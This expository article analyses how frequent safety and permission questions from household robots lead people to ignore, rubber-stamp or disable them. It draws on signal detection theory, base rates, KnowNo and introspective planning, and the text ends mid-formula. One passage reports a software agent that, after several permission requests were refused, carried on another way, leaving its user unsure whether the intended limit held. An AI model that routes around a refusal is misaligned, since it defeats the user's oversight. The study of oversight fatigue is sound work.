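# How frequent questions from household robots lead people to ignore, rubber-stamp or disable them

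## What a household robot asks, and how people stop answering with care

A household robot does chores in a home, such as tidying, folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. Homes differ, and the robot's designers have never seen most of them, so the robot will sometimes not know what to do next or whether it is safe. It can then stop and ask a person. A query is any such request for an answer, choice or permission before the robot goes on. Queries work as a safeguard only if people pay attention to them, and people who get many questions, nearly all about harmless things, may stop answering, say yes without looking, or switch the questions off.

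In an invented example, someone tells a kitchen robot to warm some soup one morning, and it asks which of two bowls to use. Both are microwave-safe and nobody minds which it picks. Later it asks whether it may throw away a bottle with a little oil left in it. After lunch it asks whether the pan on the stove is cool enough to lift, though the pan has been cold for an hour. At six, with a child at the table and the phone ringing, it asks whether it may move a lamp whose cable runs behind a glass pitcher. The person calls out yes from across the room, as they have done all day. But the cable passes through the pitcher's handle, and when the robot lifts the lamp, the pitcher falls off the table next to the child.

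The example of the lamp and the pitcher comes from *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on dangers that a robot's rules don't cover. The example is hard because the arm never touches the pitcher, so a robot that checks only for collisions between the two would detect no problem.

### What the queries are about

The question about the bowl concerned what the person meant. A robot asks this kind of question to learn which object or goal the person has in mind, and the question can be very general. In *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist a person over many tasks, one prompt has a language model decide whether the robot should ask "What is your true intent?" The model also receives a count of the questions already asked and a daily budget for them, so some designers already try to limit how often a robot asks.

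The question about the bottle was a permission query, because the robot had a plan and needed permission to carry it out. With the pan, it lacked a fact about danger. The question about the lamp is harder to classify, because the robot phrased it as a request for permission when it needed to know whether the cable would pull on something.

Some questions take more effort to answer than others. People can say which bowl they want without getting up, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. Permission is even easier to give, since "yes" works as an answer to every request for it. To answer a question about danger, a person may have to walk across the room and look behind the pitcher.

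Real questions mix these kinds. In the standard example, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. Asking "which bowl?" settles a preference and may also prevent a fire. A person who hears only a question of preference might well say "the big one" without considering whether that bowl is metal.

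In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tried to define when a robot should ask questions. Their dataset pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions. Of the ambiguous instructions, 42% depend on a person's preferences, 42.5% on common sense and 15.5% on safety. The researchers want a robot to ask about preferences every time, since nobody can guess them, and to hold back from asking about the rest. Asking whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad, for example, would be over-asking, which means asking when the right action was already clear or when the person's answer could not change it.

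AmbiK considers an obvious question less of a nuisance when it concerns safety. That seems right for a single question, but it is much less clear for the fiftieth. AmbiK can't be used to test this, because every task in it starts without any history between the person and the robot.

### From a question to protection

For a query to prevent harm, four things have to happen. The robot has to ask about the hazardous action, the person has to attend to the question, the person has to recognise the danger and refuse, and the robot has to obey. Each step works only on what the step before let through, so the shares multiply. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a robot asks about 90% of hazardous actions, that the person attends to 80% of those queries, spots the danger in 90% of the cases they attend to, and that the robot obeys 95% of refusals. Then

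0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62,

and the queries stop about 62% of hazardous actions. If the person's attention falls to 30%, the result falls to about 23%, with the same robot running the same software.

KnowNo, a system built by Ren and colleagues, decides when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps and scores them. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses a few hundred worked examples to set a cut-off, and discards every option that scores below it. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or halts the task. The designer chooses a tolerable error rate, say 15%, and the method guarantees with high confidence that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks correctly, provided that they come from the same range of situations as the worked examples.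 The guarantee also depends on "the assumption of accurate human help", which fails in a busy kitchen at dinnertime.

Whether a person can recognise a danger depends partly on the information in the question. A similar problem occurs with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and ask the user to approve certain steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that their approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, even a fairly attentive person could say yes to "May I move the lamp?" because the question doesn't mention the cable.

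A robot can obey a refusal and still do what the person wanted to prevent if the refusal covers only one way of doing it. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's permission requests, and the agent carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. Similarly, a household robot told not to lift a lamp might slide it along the table, which pulls the cable just as hard.

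### Ignoring, rubber-stamping and disabling

When people ignore a query, the task stalls, which is annoying and often but not always safe. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that abandons a request while carrying a full container and still has to put the container down somewhere. A robot that waits for an answer while holding a pot of hot water has the same problem. The outcome also depends on what the designer has programmed the robot to do after a minute of silence, because a robot that then goes ahead is treating silence as a yes.

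Rubber-stamping means approving a robot's request without examining what it proposes, which leaves a false record of consent. If the robot asks about a lamp and someone approves a second later without checking, the log looks much the same as it would if they had checked. Anyone who later studies such logs could mistake a long run of approvals for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against that reading for software, where people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work.

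People who disable the queries have no check left. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and classified 80 of them under automatic approval, a category that includes users who had turned on a mode that lets every action through. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Some coding tools also offer a partial version, in which the user approves a kind of action for the whole session or longer. A household that had once told its robot it could always move lamps would have heard no question that evening.

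Rubber-stamping may be harder to guard against than disabling, though disabling sounds worse. When the questions are off, the household can know it, and a designer can make the robot slower and more cautious to compensate. A quick "yes" gives the robot no sign that nobody considered the question, and everyone involved believes that a person checked.

This can happen even when people don't dislike the questions. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared ways of teaching a household robot about a person's belongings. Participants worried less about what the robot might be missing when the robot asked questions, and their overall workload did not differ significantly between the methods. Still, the version that asked during the task had the highest mean score for interruption, 3.20, compared with 2.28 for a version that saved its questions until the end. A robot can only save questions that can wait, such as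 where the mugs go, so it would still have to interrupt to ask whether a pan is hot.

### Fatigue, habituation and complacency

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. It is very general and happens without a deliberate decision. For example, people gradually stop noticing a sound that never leads to anything. Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Its likely causes include habituation, overload, and a sensible choice to spend effort elsewhere when the alarms are nearly always wrong.

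Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Unlike alarm fatigue, it can develop without needless signals. Someone whose robot has loaded the dishwasher perfectly for a year may stop checking it, even if the robot has never asked a question. Reducing the robot's signals would help with alarm fatigue but not complacency, which it might make worse.

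When a robot asks permission, a person's fatigue with its questions is hard to separate from their trust in its plans. Each harmless query interrupts the person needlessly and is also another case in which the robot's plan turned out fine, so after a hundred of them the person has reason to feel both.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found this problem among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, their approvals went up and they wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers whether the agents had earned the reviewers' trust, whether a growing backlog put pressure on them, or whether they had become habituated. It favours habituation because reviewers who merely trusted the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That inference seems too strong, since people who trust a source with good reason usually check it less, and the paper itself grants that some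 of the reduced effort may be rational. In a household, the cause matters more after an accident than during it, because somebody then has to decide whether to cut the number of questions or give people a reason to look.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Designers can deal with many hazards in advance. Tsai and colleagues describe a safety filter that, in a kitchen setting, blocked a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. A robot with such a filter doesn't need to ask about the metal cup. An unlisted hazard is a danger that the robot's designers did not name, train for or test, such as the cable through the pitcher's handle. Lamps, cables and pitchers are familiar objects, but the danger came from how they happened to be arranged that evening, and no list of arrangements could be complete.

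Some evidence from physical robots suggests that the difficulty is in understanding the scene. The same paper reports on CORE, a method that uses camera images to determine where a robot may safely go. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, rather than from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

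A person seems the natural fallback here, because people know their own homes, can look from another side, and know from experience what falls when something tugs on it. Tsai and colleagues recommend that a robot unable to see whether the cable passes through the handle should look from another viewpoint or ask the user before it moves the lamp. Looking again first has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone's attention. They similarly propose that if an interruption cut short the rinsing of a cloth used to wipe up paint, the robot should check the cloth again or ask for confirmation before using it on a pale chair. A person who was out of the room during the rinsing would have to unfold the cloth to check, which is more work than saying yes.

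Asking has two weaknesses as a fallback for unlisted hazards. First, the robot asks only if it has a reason for doubt, and it has none if its cameras never pick out the cable. A designer can lower the threshold so that the robot also asks when its doubts are faint, but real hazards are rare, so nearly all the added questions will be about harmless lamps. Second, a robot that cannot identify a danger cannot describe it either, so it asks only for permission, and the person has to find the hazard without help.

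### Home robots in late 2026

Robots that could ask such questions are only starting to reach homes. The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported in October that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. That 56% was 237 of 420 trials, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026). A trial counted as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety, as *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (腾讯科技) explains.

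Robots do better at narrower jobs. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours, with a success rate of 99.5% and at 68% of a human worker's pace. LG and Weave Robotics sell home humanoids for several thousand dollars, though DeGeurin considers them products for early adopters. The company Sunday has been testing its robot Memo in family homes since autumn 2026, mainly on laundry, and does not yet sell it to the public.

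In some homes, a remote operator handles the robot's uncertainty instead of the householder. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the home robot Neo remotely for some of its chores. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics opened a cleaning service to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, as CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August. Human pilots steer its robots remotely. By November the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), and on one visit the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. When a pilot is at the controls, an employee judges whether a lamp is safe to move, and the householder may never be asked.

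Researchers have had little chance to watch a family answer an autonomous robot's safety questions for a year, so most of the evidence comes from places where people have used alarms and automation for much longer. Hospitals are a good place to study alarm fatigue because staff work among monitors that sound all day. Researchers look for complacency in cockpits and flight simulators because pilots supervise autopilots that are nearly always right. Approval prompts in software are the most similar in form, since a machine proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. The computer can also record every answer.

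Unlike nurses and pilots, a parent making dinner has no training, colleagues or professional duty to respond, and can usually turn the robot's questions off without asking anyone. But a robot that does one load of laundry a day may ask questions far less often than a hospital monitor raises alarms, and the person answering knows the house. Because these differences have opposing effects, it is risky to assume that a rate measured on a ward or in a cockpit applies in a home.

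## Why most questions about rare hazards are false alarms

A robot that asks about rare hazards will mostly ask about harmless actions, even if it tells the two apart quite well, because harmless actions are far more common. This part of the problem would arise in any home, however patient the people who live there.

### Two overlapping distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory is the usual tool for analysing decisions of this kind, in which someone has to answer yes or no on imperfect evidence. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives examples ranging from hearing a faint tone to judging whether a defendant is guilty.

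Suppose that before each action a robot computes a suspicion score, a number for how dangerous the action looks. Hazardous actions score higher on average, but the scores vary. A harmless lamp may look dangerous because its cable is in an odd place, and a dangerous one may look ordinary because a pitcher hides part of the cable. On a graph, the scores of harmless actions form a bell-shaped hump, which the theory calls noise. The scores of hazardous actions form a second hump, called the signal, which lies further to the right and overlaps the first. The designer picks a threshold, or criterion, and the robot asks whenever the score exceeds it.

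The hit rate is the share of hazardous actions that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard tutorial, gives an example in which the centres of the humps are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation above the centre of the noise hump. The hit rate is then 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. Raising the threshold would lower both rates.

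The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If both humps are normal curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The position of the threshold is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

which is zero when the threshold lies midway between the humps and negative when the robot leans towards asking. Sensitivity depends on the robot's cameras and software, while the designer can change the threshold in a minute.

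Accuracy mixes up how well someone can tell two cases apart, measured by d′, with how readily they say yes. Wixted compares two imaginary people in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2. One scores 84% and the other only 74%, because the second says "I've seen this before" too readily. This distortion is much worse when hazards are rare. If 1 action in 10,000 is hazardous, a robot that never asks is right 99.99% of the time. A robot that catches 90% of hazards and asks needlessly about 5% of harmless actions is right only about 95% of the time, though most people would prefer it.

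### Two hundred actions a day

A person who hears a question wants to know how likely it is to concern a real hazard. This is the positive predictive value, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of actions that are hazardous. The robot asks about a share H of those, so hazardous actions that lead to a question make up pH of all actions. Harmless actions that lead to a question make up (1 − p)F. The positive predictive value is the first quantity divided by the total:

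PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F].

Take a robot that performs 200 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These figures are invented, and the hazard rate in particular is a guess. Then

PPV = 0.00009 ÷ (0.00009 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.0018.

The robot asks about 10 questions a day. About 1 in 556 concerns a real hazard, or about one every 56 days. About once every 500 days, the robot does something hazardous without asking.

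The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. Before the robot asks, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 9,999. A question multiplies them by H ÷ F, which is 18, so they become roughly 1 to 556. The question is therefore quite good evidence of a hazard, but it is still almost always a false alarm.

People find it hard to believe that an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers software that checks a computer network's logs for break-ins, where 20 of the million entries each day belong to attacks. Even if the software caught every attack, its false-alarm rate would have to be about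 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. When a hazard is rare, whether people can believe an alarm depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of real hazards the detector catches.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most collision warnings would be false, even though engineers had built sensitive detectors with low false-alarm rates.

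### Moving the threshold and seeing better

The table shows what happens to the invented robot when one thing changes at a time. In the rows where the threshold changes, d′ stays at about 2.9.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Questions a day | Share about a real hazard | Days between hazards it never asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 5% | 10 | 1 in 556 | 500 |
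| Lower threshold | 99% | 27% | 55 | 1 in 2,770 | 5,000 |
| Higher threshold | 73% | 1% | 2 | 1 in 139 | 182 |
| Much higher threshold | 43% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 in 24 | 88 |
| Ten times as many hazards | 90% | 5% | 10 | 1 in 57 | 50 |
| One-tenth as many hazards | 90% | 5% | 10 | 1 in 5,556 | 5,000 |
| Better sensitivity (d′ of 3.9) | 90% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 in 57 | 500 |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions but makes the robot miss more hazards, and limiting the number of questions has much the same effect. At every threshold in the table, too many questions are false alarms for people to believe them. Even a robot that fails to ask about more than half of all hazards asks about 23 harmless actions for each dangerous one.

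The hazard rate barely affects how often the robot asks, because nearly all its questions come from harmless actions. It asks about ten times a day whether the home is dangerous or safe. A family that childproofs its kitchen will hear about as many questions as before, but each one is less likely to be about a real hazard.

Better sensitivity cuts the number of questions to a tenth without missing any more hazards. Stanislaw and Todorov note that only a smaller overlap between the hazard and no-hazard distributions can raise hits and reduce false alarms together. For a robot, that could mean a better camera or a second look from another angle before it asks. But for half of its questions to be about real hazards at the same hit rate, the robot would need a false-alarm rate of about 9 in 100,000, or a sensitivity (d′) of about 5. That d′ is only a rough guide, since real distributions are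 rarely bell curves of equal width, but the formula for the positive predictive value doesn't depend on their shape.

The 90% is also an average over different kinds of hazard, and the robot could be much less sensitive to an unlisted one. If d′ for that hazard were 1, the same threshold would catch only 26% of cases. If the cameras never picked out the cable, d′ would be 0 and the robot would ask about 5% of such cases, the same rate as for harmless lamps.

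Where should the designer put the threshold? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard answer. The robot should ask when what it sees is sufficiently more likely with a hazard than without one, and the required ratio is

(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a needless question ÷ cost of a missed hazard).

The robot in the starting example asks at a ratio of about 1.7, which is the right threshold if a missed hazard is as bad as about 5,900 needless questions. At 20 seconds each, those questions would take up 33 hours of somebody's time. Equating a missed hazard with that much lost time seems to understate the harm of a scalded child and overstate the harm of a broken pitcher. The calculation also assumes that every question about a hazard prevents it. If the person stops only half of the hazards the robot asks about, the harm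 has to be twice as great to justify the same threshold.

### The person as a second detector

The person who answers the robot's question is also a detector. Their sensitivity depends on what they can see and how hard they look, and they have a threshold for saying no. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses people who oversee AI in these terms.

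Two detectors together do better than one, but often only slightly. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best result that a person and a yes-or-no alert can reach together. If each has a d′ of 1, their combined d′ is at most about 1.3. A person with a d′ of 1 gains almost nothing from an alert with a d′ of 0.5, and adds almost nothing to an alert with a d′ of 2. People reach these limits only if they give the alert exactly the right weight. In the experiments they review, people mostly adjusted their thresholds too little, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". If a person trusts the machine too much or too little, the pair can even do worse than the better detector alone.

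Conditions in a household are less favourable than those in Meyer and Kuchar's model. In the model, a person judges every event, whether or not the alert sounds, but a householder usually judges only the actions that the robot asks about and can't catch its mistakes in the rest. The model also assumes that the person and the machine make errors independently, but a pitcher that hides a cable from the robot's camera may well hide it from someone across the room.

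A robot's question should make a sensible person more willing to refuse, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose that refusing a harmless action wastes 5 minutes and allowing a hazardous one loses 10 hours. Without the question, the person should object only if what they see is at least 83 times as likely with a hazard as without one. The question lowers that threshold by a factor of 18, to about 4.6 times. A glance from the stove rarely gives evidence that strong, so a person who only glances will say yes. To do better, they have to go and look, which takes time.

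### When approving unread is the cheaper choice

Let q be the chance that a question concerns a real hazard, L the harm if the hazard goes ahead, s the chance that reading the question properly reveals the hazard, and r the cost of reading, including any walk across the room. Approving unread costs qL on average. Reading first costs r + q(1 − s)L, since some hazards get past a careful reader as well. Approving unread is therefore cheaper when

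r > q × s × L.

In the starting example, q is 1 in 556. Suppose that reading a question takes 20 seconds and reveals 80% of hazards. If the harm is a broken pitcher that takes half an hour to sweep up, reading takes 20 seconds and saves 2.6 seconds on average. The harm would have to take up almost four hours of the person's time before reading saved more time than it took.

Herley (2009) made this argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley argued that advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm, and that most advice fails this test, though experts tend to call people lazy for ignoring advice about passwords and suspicious web addresses. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, then advice to everyone must take less than 0.98 seconds a day to save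 time overall. Herley estimated that spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take users 164 times as much time as they lose to the fraud it was meant to prevent.

Browser warnings about faulty security certificates are the closest parallel to a robot's questions. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm, partly because fraudulent sites avoided certificates. The warnings people saw came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Users responded to the average case rather than the worst case that experts used to justify the warnings. Herley concluded that it may be difficult or impossible to design worthwhile advice about very rare attacks, and the same may be true of a robot's questions about very rare hazards.

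The argument is weaker in a kitchen. Banks absorbed most of the fraud losses that Herley discussed, and much of the remaining harm was lost time. In a home the harm can be an injury, and the person hurt may be a child instead of the adult who saved 20 seconds. Severe outcomes also account for most of the average loss. If 1 hazard in 100 causes an injury that the family would count as equal to 10,000 lost hours, then L is at least 100 hours and reading is worth more than eight minutes per question, so the same person with the same robot should read every question.

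A family can't tell from experience which of these cases it is in. After 556 questions, there is still a 37% chance that none of them concerned a real hazard. A person who stops reading the questions at that point may be reasoning well from a small sample and still be wrong about the next one.

### Calculation or habituation

Herley describes users who weigh whether caution is worth the effort. Habituation could produce the same behaviour without any weighing, and this explanation is common in discussions of AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. This describes the behaviour but doesn't show that habituation causes it.

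*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less and less often. This could give a useful warning, but as with the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, a decline wouldn't show whether the cause was habituation or rational learning. Rational learning would also produce a decline, because newcomers don't know how rare hazards are and find out by answering questions.

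Changing only the look or sound of the question would be a better test. A new chime carries no information about hazards, so someone who calculates whether a question is worth reading should ignore the change, while a habituated person should pay more attention for a while. A week away from the robot should have a similar effect, because habituation usually wears off with rest. Researchers could also tell people the true hazard rate at the start. People who calculate would then have nothing to learn and should read about as often in the second month as on the first day, unless their circumstances changed, while habituated people would still read less over time.

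Varying the effort and the stakes can also help distinguish calculation from habituation. If the robot's question shows a close-up of the cable, so that checking takes 2 seconds instead of 20, a person who weighs effort against risk should start reading again at once. That person should also read questions about the stove more carefully than questions about cushions, even when both arrive in the same voice. Habituation would tend to spread across questions that look and sound alike, whatever they concern.

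Signal detection measures can show whether a person has become readier to say yes or worse at telling hazards from harmless actions. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors who find fewer faults late in a shift have usually become less willing to report faults rather than less able to detect them, and that remedies based on the wrong diagnosis would fail. But the measures can't show why a person has stopped looking, because sensitivity falls whether they decided to stop or drifted into it. Most people probably do some of both. A designer who is unsure of the cause would do better to make questions rarer and quicker to check, which helps either way, than to add new alert sounds.

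### Why a high approval rate proves little

In the starting example, a person who reads every question and never makes a mistake approves 99.8% of them. Over 56 days, that person says no about once, while someone who approves everything without reading never does.

Wixted describes the same problem in memory research. A person studies 25 faces, sees them again, and says that each one is familiar. They may have an excellent memory, or they may remember nothing and say yes to every face. The researcher can tell which only by mixing in faces the person has never seen. A household's log has almost no equivalent of those new faces, because nearly every action in it was harmless and "yes" was the right answer. The standard formula for d′, which here would measure how well someone tells harmful actions from harmless ones, gives no value for someone who has never refused anything.

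It can take months to collect enough answers to tell whether someone is checking the questions. A careful person who catches 80% of the hazards put to them and never refuses a harmless action would have to answer about 2,100 questions, or seven months' worth, to have a 95% chance of refusing even once. Real people also refuse harmless actions by mistake or on a whim, so a few refusals are weak evidence that someone is careful. The same caution applies to the approval rates that researchers measure in software.

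Response times can also help. A yes within one second is suspicious if the person had to look behind a pitcher to answer properly, but not if the question was about a cold pan in plain view. The most direct check is to plant questions about staged hazards and count the refusals. But one planted question a week would raise the share of questions with a hazard to find from 1 in 556 to about 1 in 63. People who knew about the tests and wanted to pass them would have a new reason to read the questions, so the tests would make them look more careful than they usually are.

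## Tests of robot planners: how often they ask without need

The 5% false-alarm rate in the previous section was invented. Tests of robot planners, the programs that choose a robot's next action, provide measured rates, but mostly for questions about unclear instructions rather than danger. Much of this work builds on KnowNo or uses it as a point of comparison. KnowNo is a 2023 system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

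### How KnowNo sets its threshold

KnowNo starts from a text description of the scene and the person's instruction. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter. Ren and colleagues score letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes plans hard to compare.

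The cut-off comes from 400 example tasks for which the researchers know the right option. For a target of 85%, they sort the 400 scores of the right options from highest to lowest and take the one in position

401 × 0.85 ≈ 341 (rounded up).

In a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off, and asks if more than one remains. About 85% of the right options in the examples passed the cut-off, so about 85% should pass in new tasks of the same kind. The researchers set the cut-off a little lower to be 99% confident of meeting the target despite chance variation in the examples. For a task with several steps, they score each example by its lowest-scoring step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

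The rule doesn't measure danger, so if "lift the lamp" is the only option left, the robot lifts the lamp even if that is dangerous. Ren and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes the text description covers the relevant objects, so it doesn't extend to a cable that the description leaves out.

In one test of the method on real robots, an arm sorted toy food, three items at a time, for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts. The robot was told only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, and it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In the other test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects into drawers and bins or chose a bowl for the microwave. With a target of 85%, it asked for help in 67% of tasks. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total,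 asked in 81%.

The help rate depends a great deal on the language model. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans for the kitchen stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%. The guarantee still held because the person helped more often.

### What happens to the guarantee when people stop reading

KnowNo's guarantee depends on accurate human help, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest accounting for human error in future versions of the method, and their results show how much such error matters.

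If a person always accepts the robot's top-ranked option, the robot does exactly what it would have done without asking. The researchers measured that case as a baseline. In the kitchen, the top-ranked plan was right in 62% of tasks, so a household that approves by habit gets the right plan that often instead of 85% of the time, even though the robot interrupts it in two-thirds of its tasks. In the sorting test, the baseline was 41%.

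Choosing at random can be even worse, because it throws away the robot's best guess. Suppose that the kitchen robot's planning errors fall evenly between tasks with and without a question, and that each question lists two options, one of them right. A random answerer then gets

0.87 × (0.33 + 0.67 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.58

of tasks right, and with three options on each list the share falls to 48%. Some kitchen tasks had more than one acceptable option, which would raise these figures.

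Most people will be somewhere between careful and careless. If the robot asks in a share a of tasks, and the person picks the right option in a share g of the cases where the list contains it, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to

1 − ε − a(1 − g),

where ε is the error rate that the designer chose to tolerate. With ε at 15%, a at 67% and g at 80%, the guarantee drops from 85% to about 72%. A designer could restore it by choosing a smaller ε, but then more options survive and the robot asks more often. If frequent questions caused the carelessness in the first place, this remedy would make it worse.

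In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had language models diagnose why a simulated robot arm had failed at a task. The models could either guess the cause or ask a scripted person, whose answers were right 80% of the time, vague 15% and wrong 5%. Four models that did no better on their own than always guessing the most common cause reached 70–81% accuracy when they asked, roughly matching the person's reliability.

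A robot can misunderstand even a truthful answer. When the scripted person said things like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of using the words in the robot's list of causes, the scores of two of the four models fell from nearly 80% to about 50%, while the other two barely changed.

### Separating needless questions from necessary ones

KnowNo's high help rates don't prove that it over-asks, because its designers made many of the test instructions ambiguous on purpose. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, introduced two measures to settle the matter:

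- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain and asks.
- The overstep rate is the share of cases in which the robot is certain and goes ahead, but is wrong.

The overask rate resembles a false-alarm rate, with clear tasks in place of harmless actions. The overstep rate differs from a miss rate because its denominator includes only the cases in which the robot didn't ask. A robot that asks about every task but one, and gets that one wrong, has an overstep rate of 100%.

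Introspective planning is meant to improve the model's judgement before anyone sets a threshold. The researchers give a language model 400 tasks with the right options for each, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are right. For a new task, the software finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about which options are valid. In the "direct" version, it names the valid options. In the "conformal" version, it scores the options, and the software keeps those that pass a cut-off set as in KnowNo.

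The safety test used 200 kitchen tasks and GPT-4 Turbo. Some instructions in the benchmark become clear once the planner considers safety, such as a choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. Others stay ambiguous. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

| Method | Overask rate | Overstep rate | Help rate | Success rate | Unsafe actions taken without asking |
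|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 51.3% | 35.3% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 1.0% |
| Introspective, conformal | 6.4% | 21.6% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 1.5% |
| Introspective, direct | 0.0% | 3.8% | 67.5% | 96.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo asked questions about half of the clear tasks, and it was wrong in a third of the cases where it didn't ask. Introspective planning reduced both unnecessary questions and wrong actions. A different threshold for asking could not have reduced both, so the improvement reflects a better ability to tell when a question is needed.

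Most of this difference is not visible in the help rate. The direct version asked in 67.5% of tasks, only ten percentage points less than KnowNo, but it never asked about a clear task. In a home where people give 20 clear instructions a day, KnowNo's overask rate would mean about ten needless questions a day, compared with about nine a week for the conformal version. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so these rates are better evidence about the methods than about robots on sale now.

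The last column amounts to two, three and one unsafe actions in 200 tasks, too few to show which method is safest. For rubber-stamping, it is more useful to know how often an unsafe option survived the cut-off. With KnowNo this happened in 7% of tasks. KnowNo took an unsafe action without asking in only 1%, so the unsafe option usually appeared in a question to the person, who could have chosen it by answering without reading.

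### Why a guarantee costs questions

The direct version did best on every measure in the table except the help rate, where lower isn't always better. However, the direct version comes with no guarantee. Liang and colleagues call this a trade-off and list the remaining gap between the two versions as a limitation.

The gap exists because a conformal cut-off must let the right option through at the promised rate, however badly the model scores it. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the cut-off must be low too, so wrong options also pass and the robot asks about clear tasks. Better scores allow a higher cut-off at the same promised rate. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to achieve this, so fewer options pass and the help rate falls substantially. It still assumes that the person always picks the right option if it is on the list.

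KnowNo's guarantee may be worth the extra questions for ordinary mistakes, since a designer can state in advance how often the robot will put things in the wrong drawer. It offers almost nothing for rare hazards. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds only on average over tasks. If 1 task in 10,000 is hazardous, getting every hazardous one wrong would barely lower the success rate. At that rate, a set of 400 examples drawn from ordinary use would contain no hazardous tasks 96% of the time.

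Designers can add dangerous examples, as Liang and colleagues did with their bowls. But the guarantee applies only to the mix of tasks in the examples, which then no longer matches the mix in a real home. No one can add an example of an unlisted hazard, either.

### Putting a price on questions

Newer planners mostly give up the guarantee and weigh each question against what it costs. *PACT* scores a robot by

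utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step),

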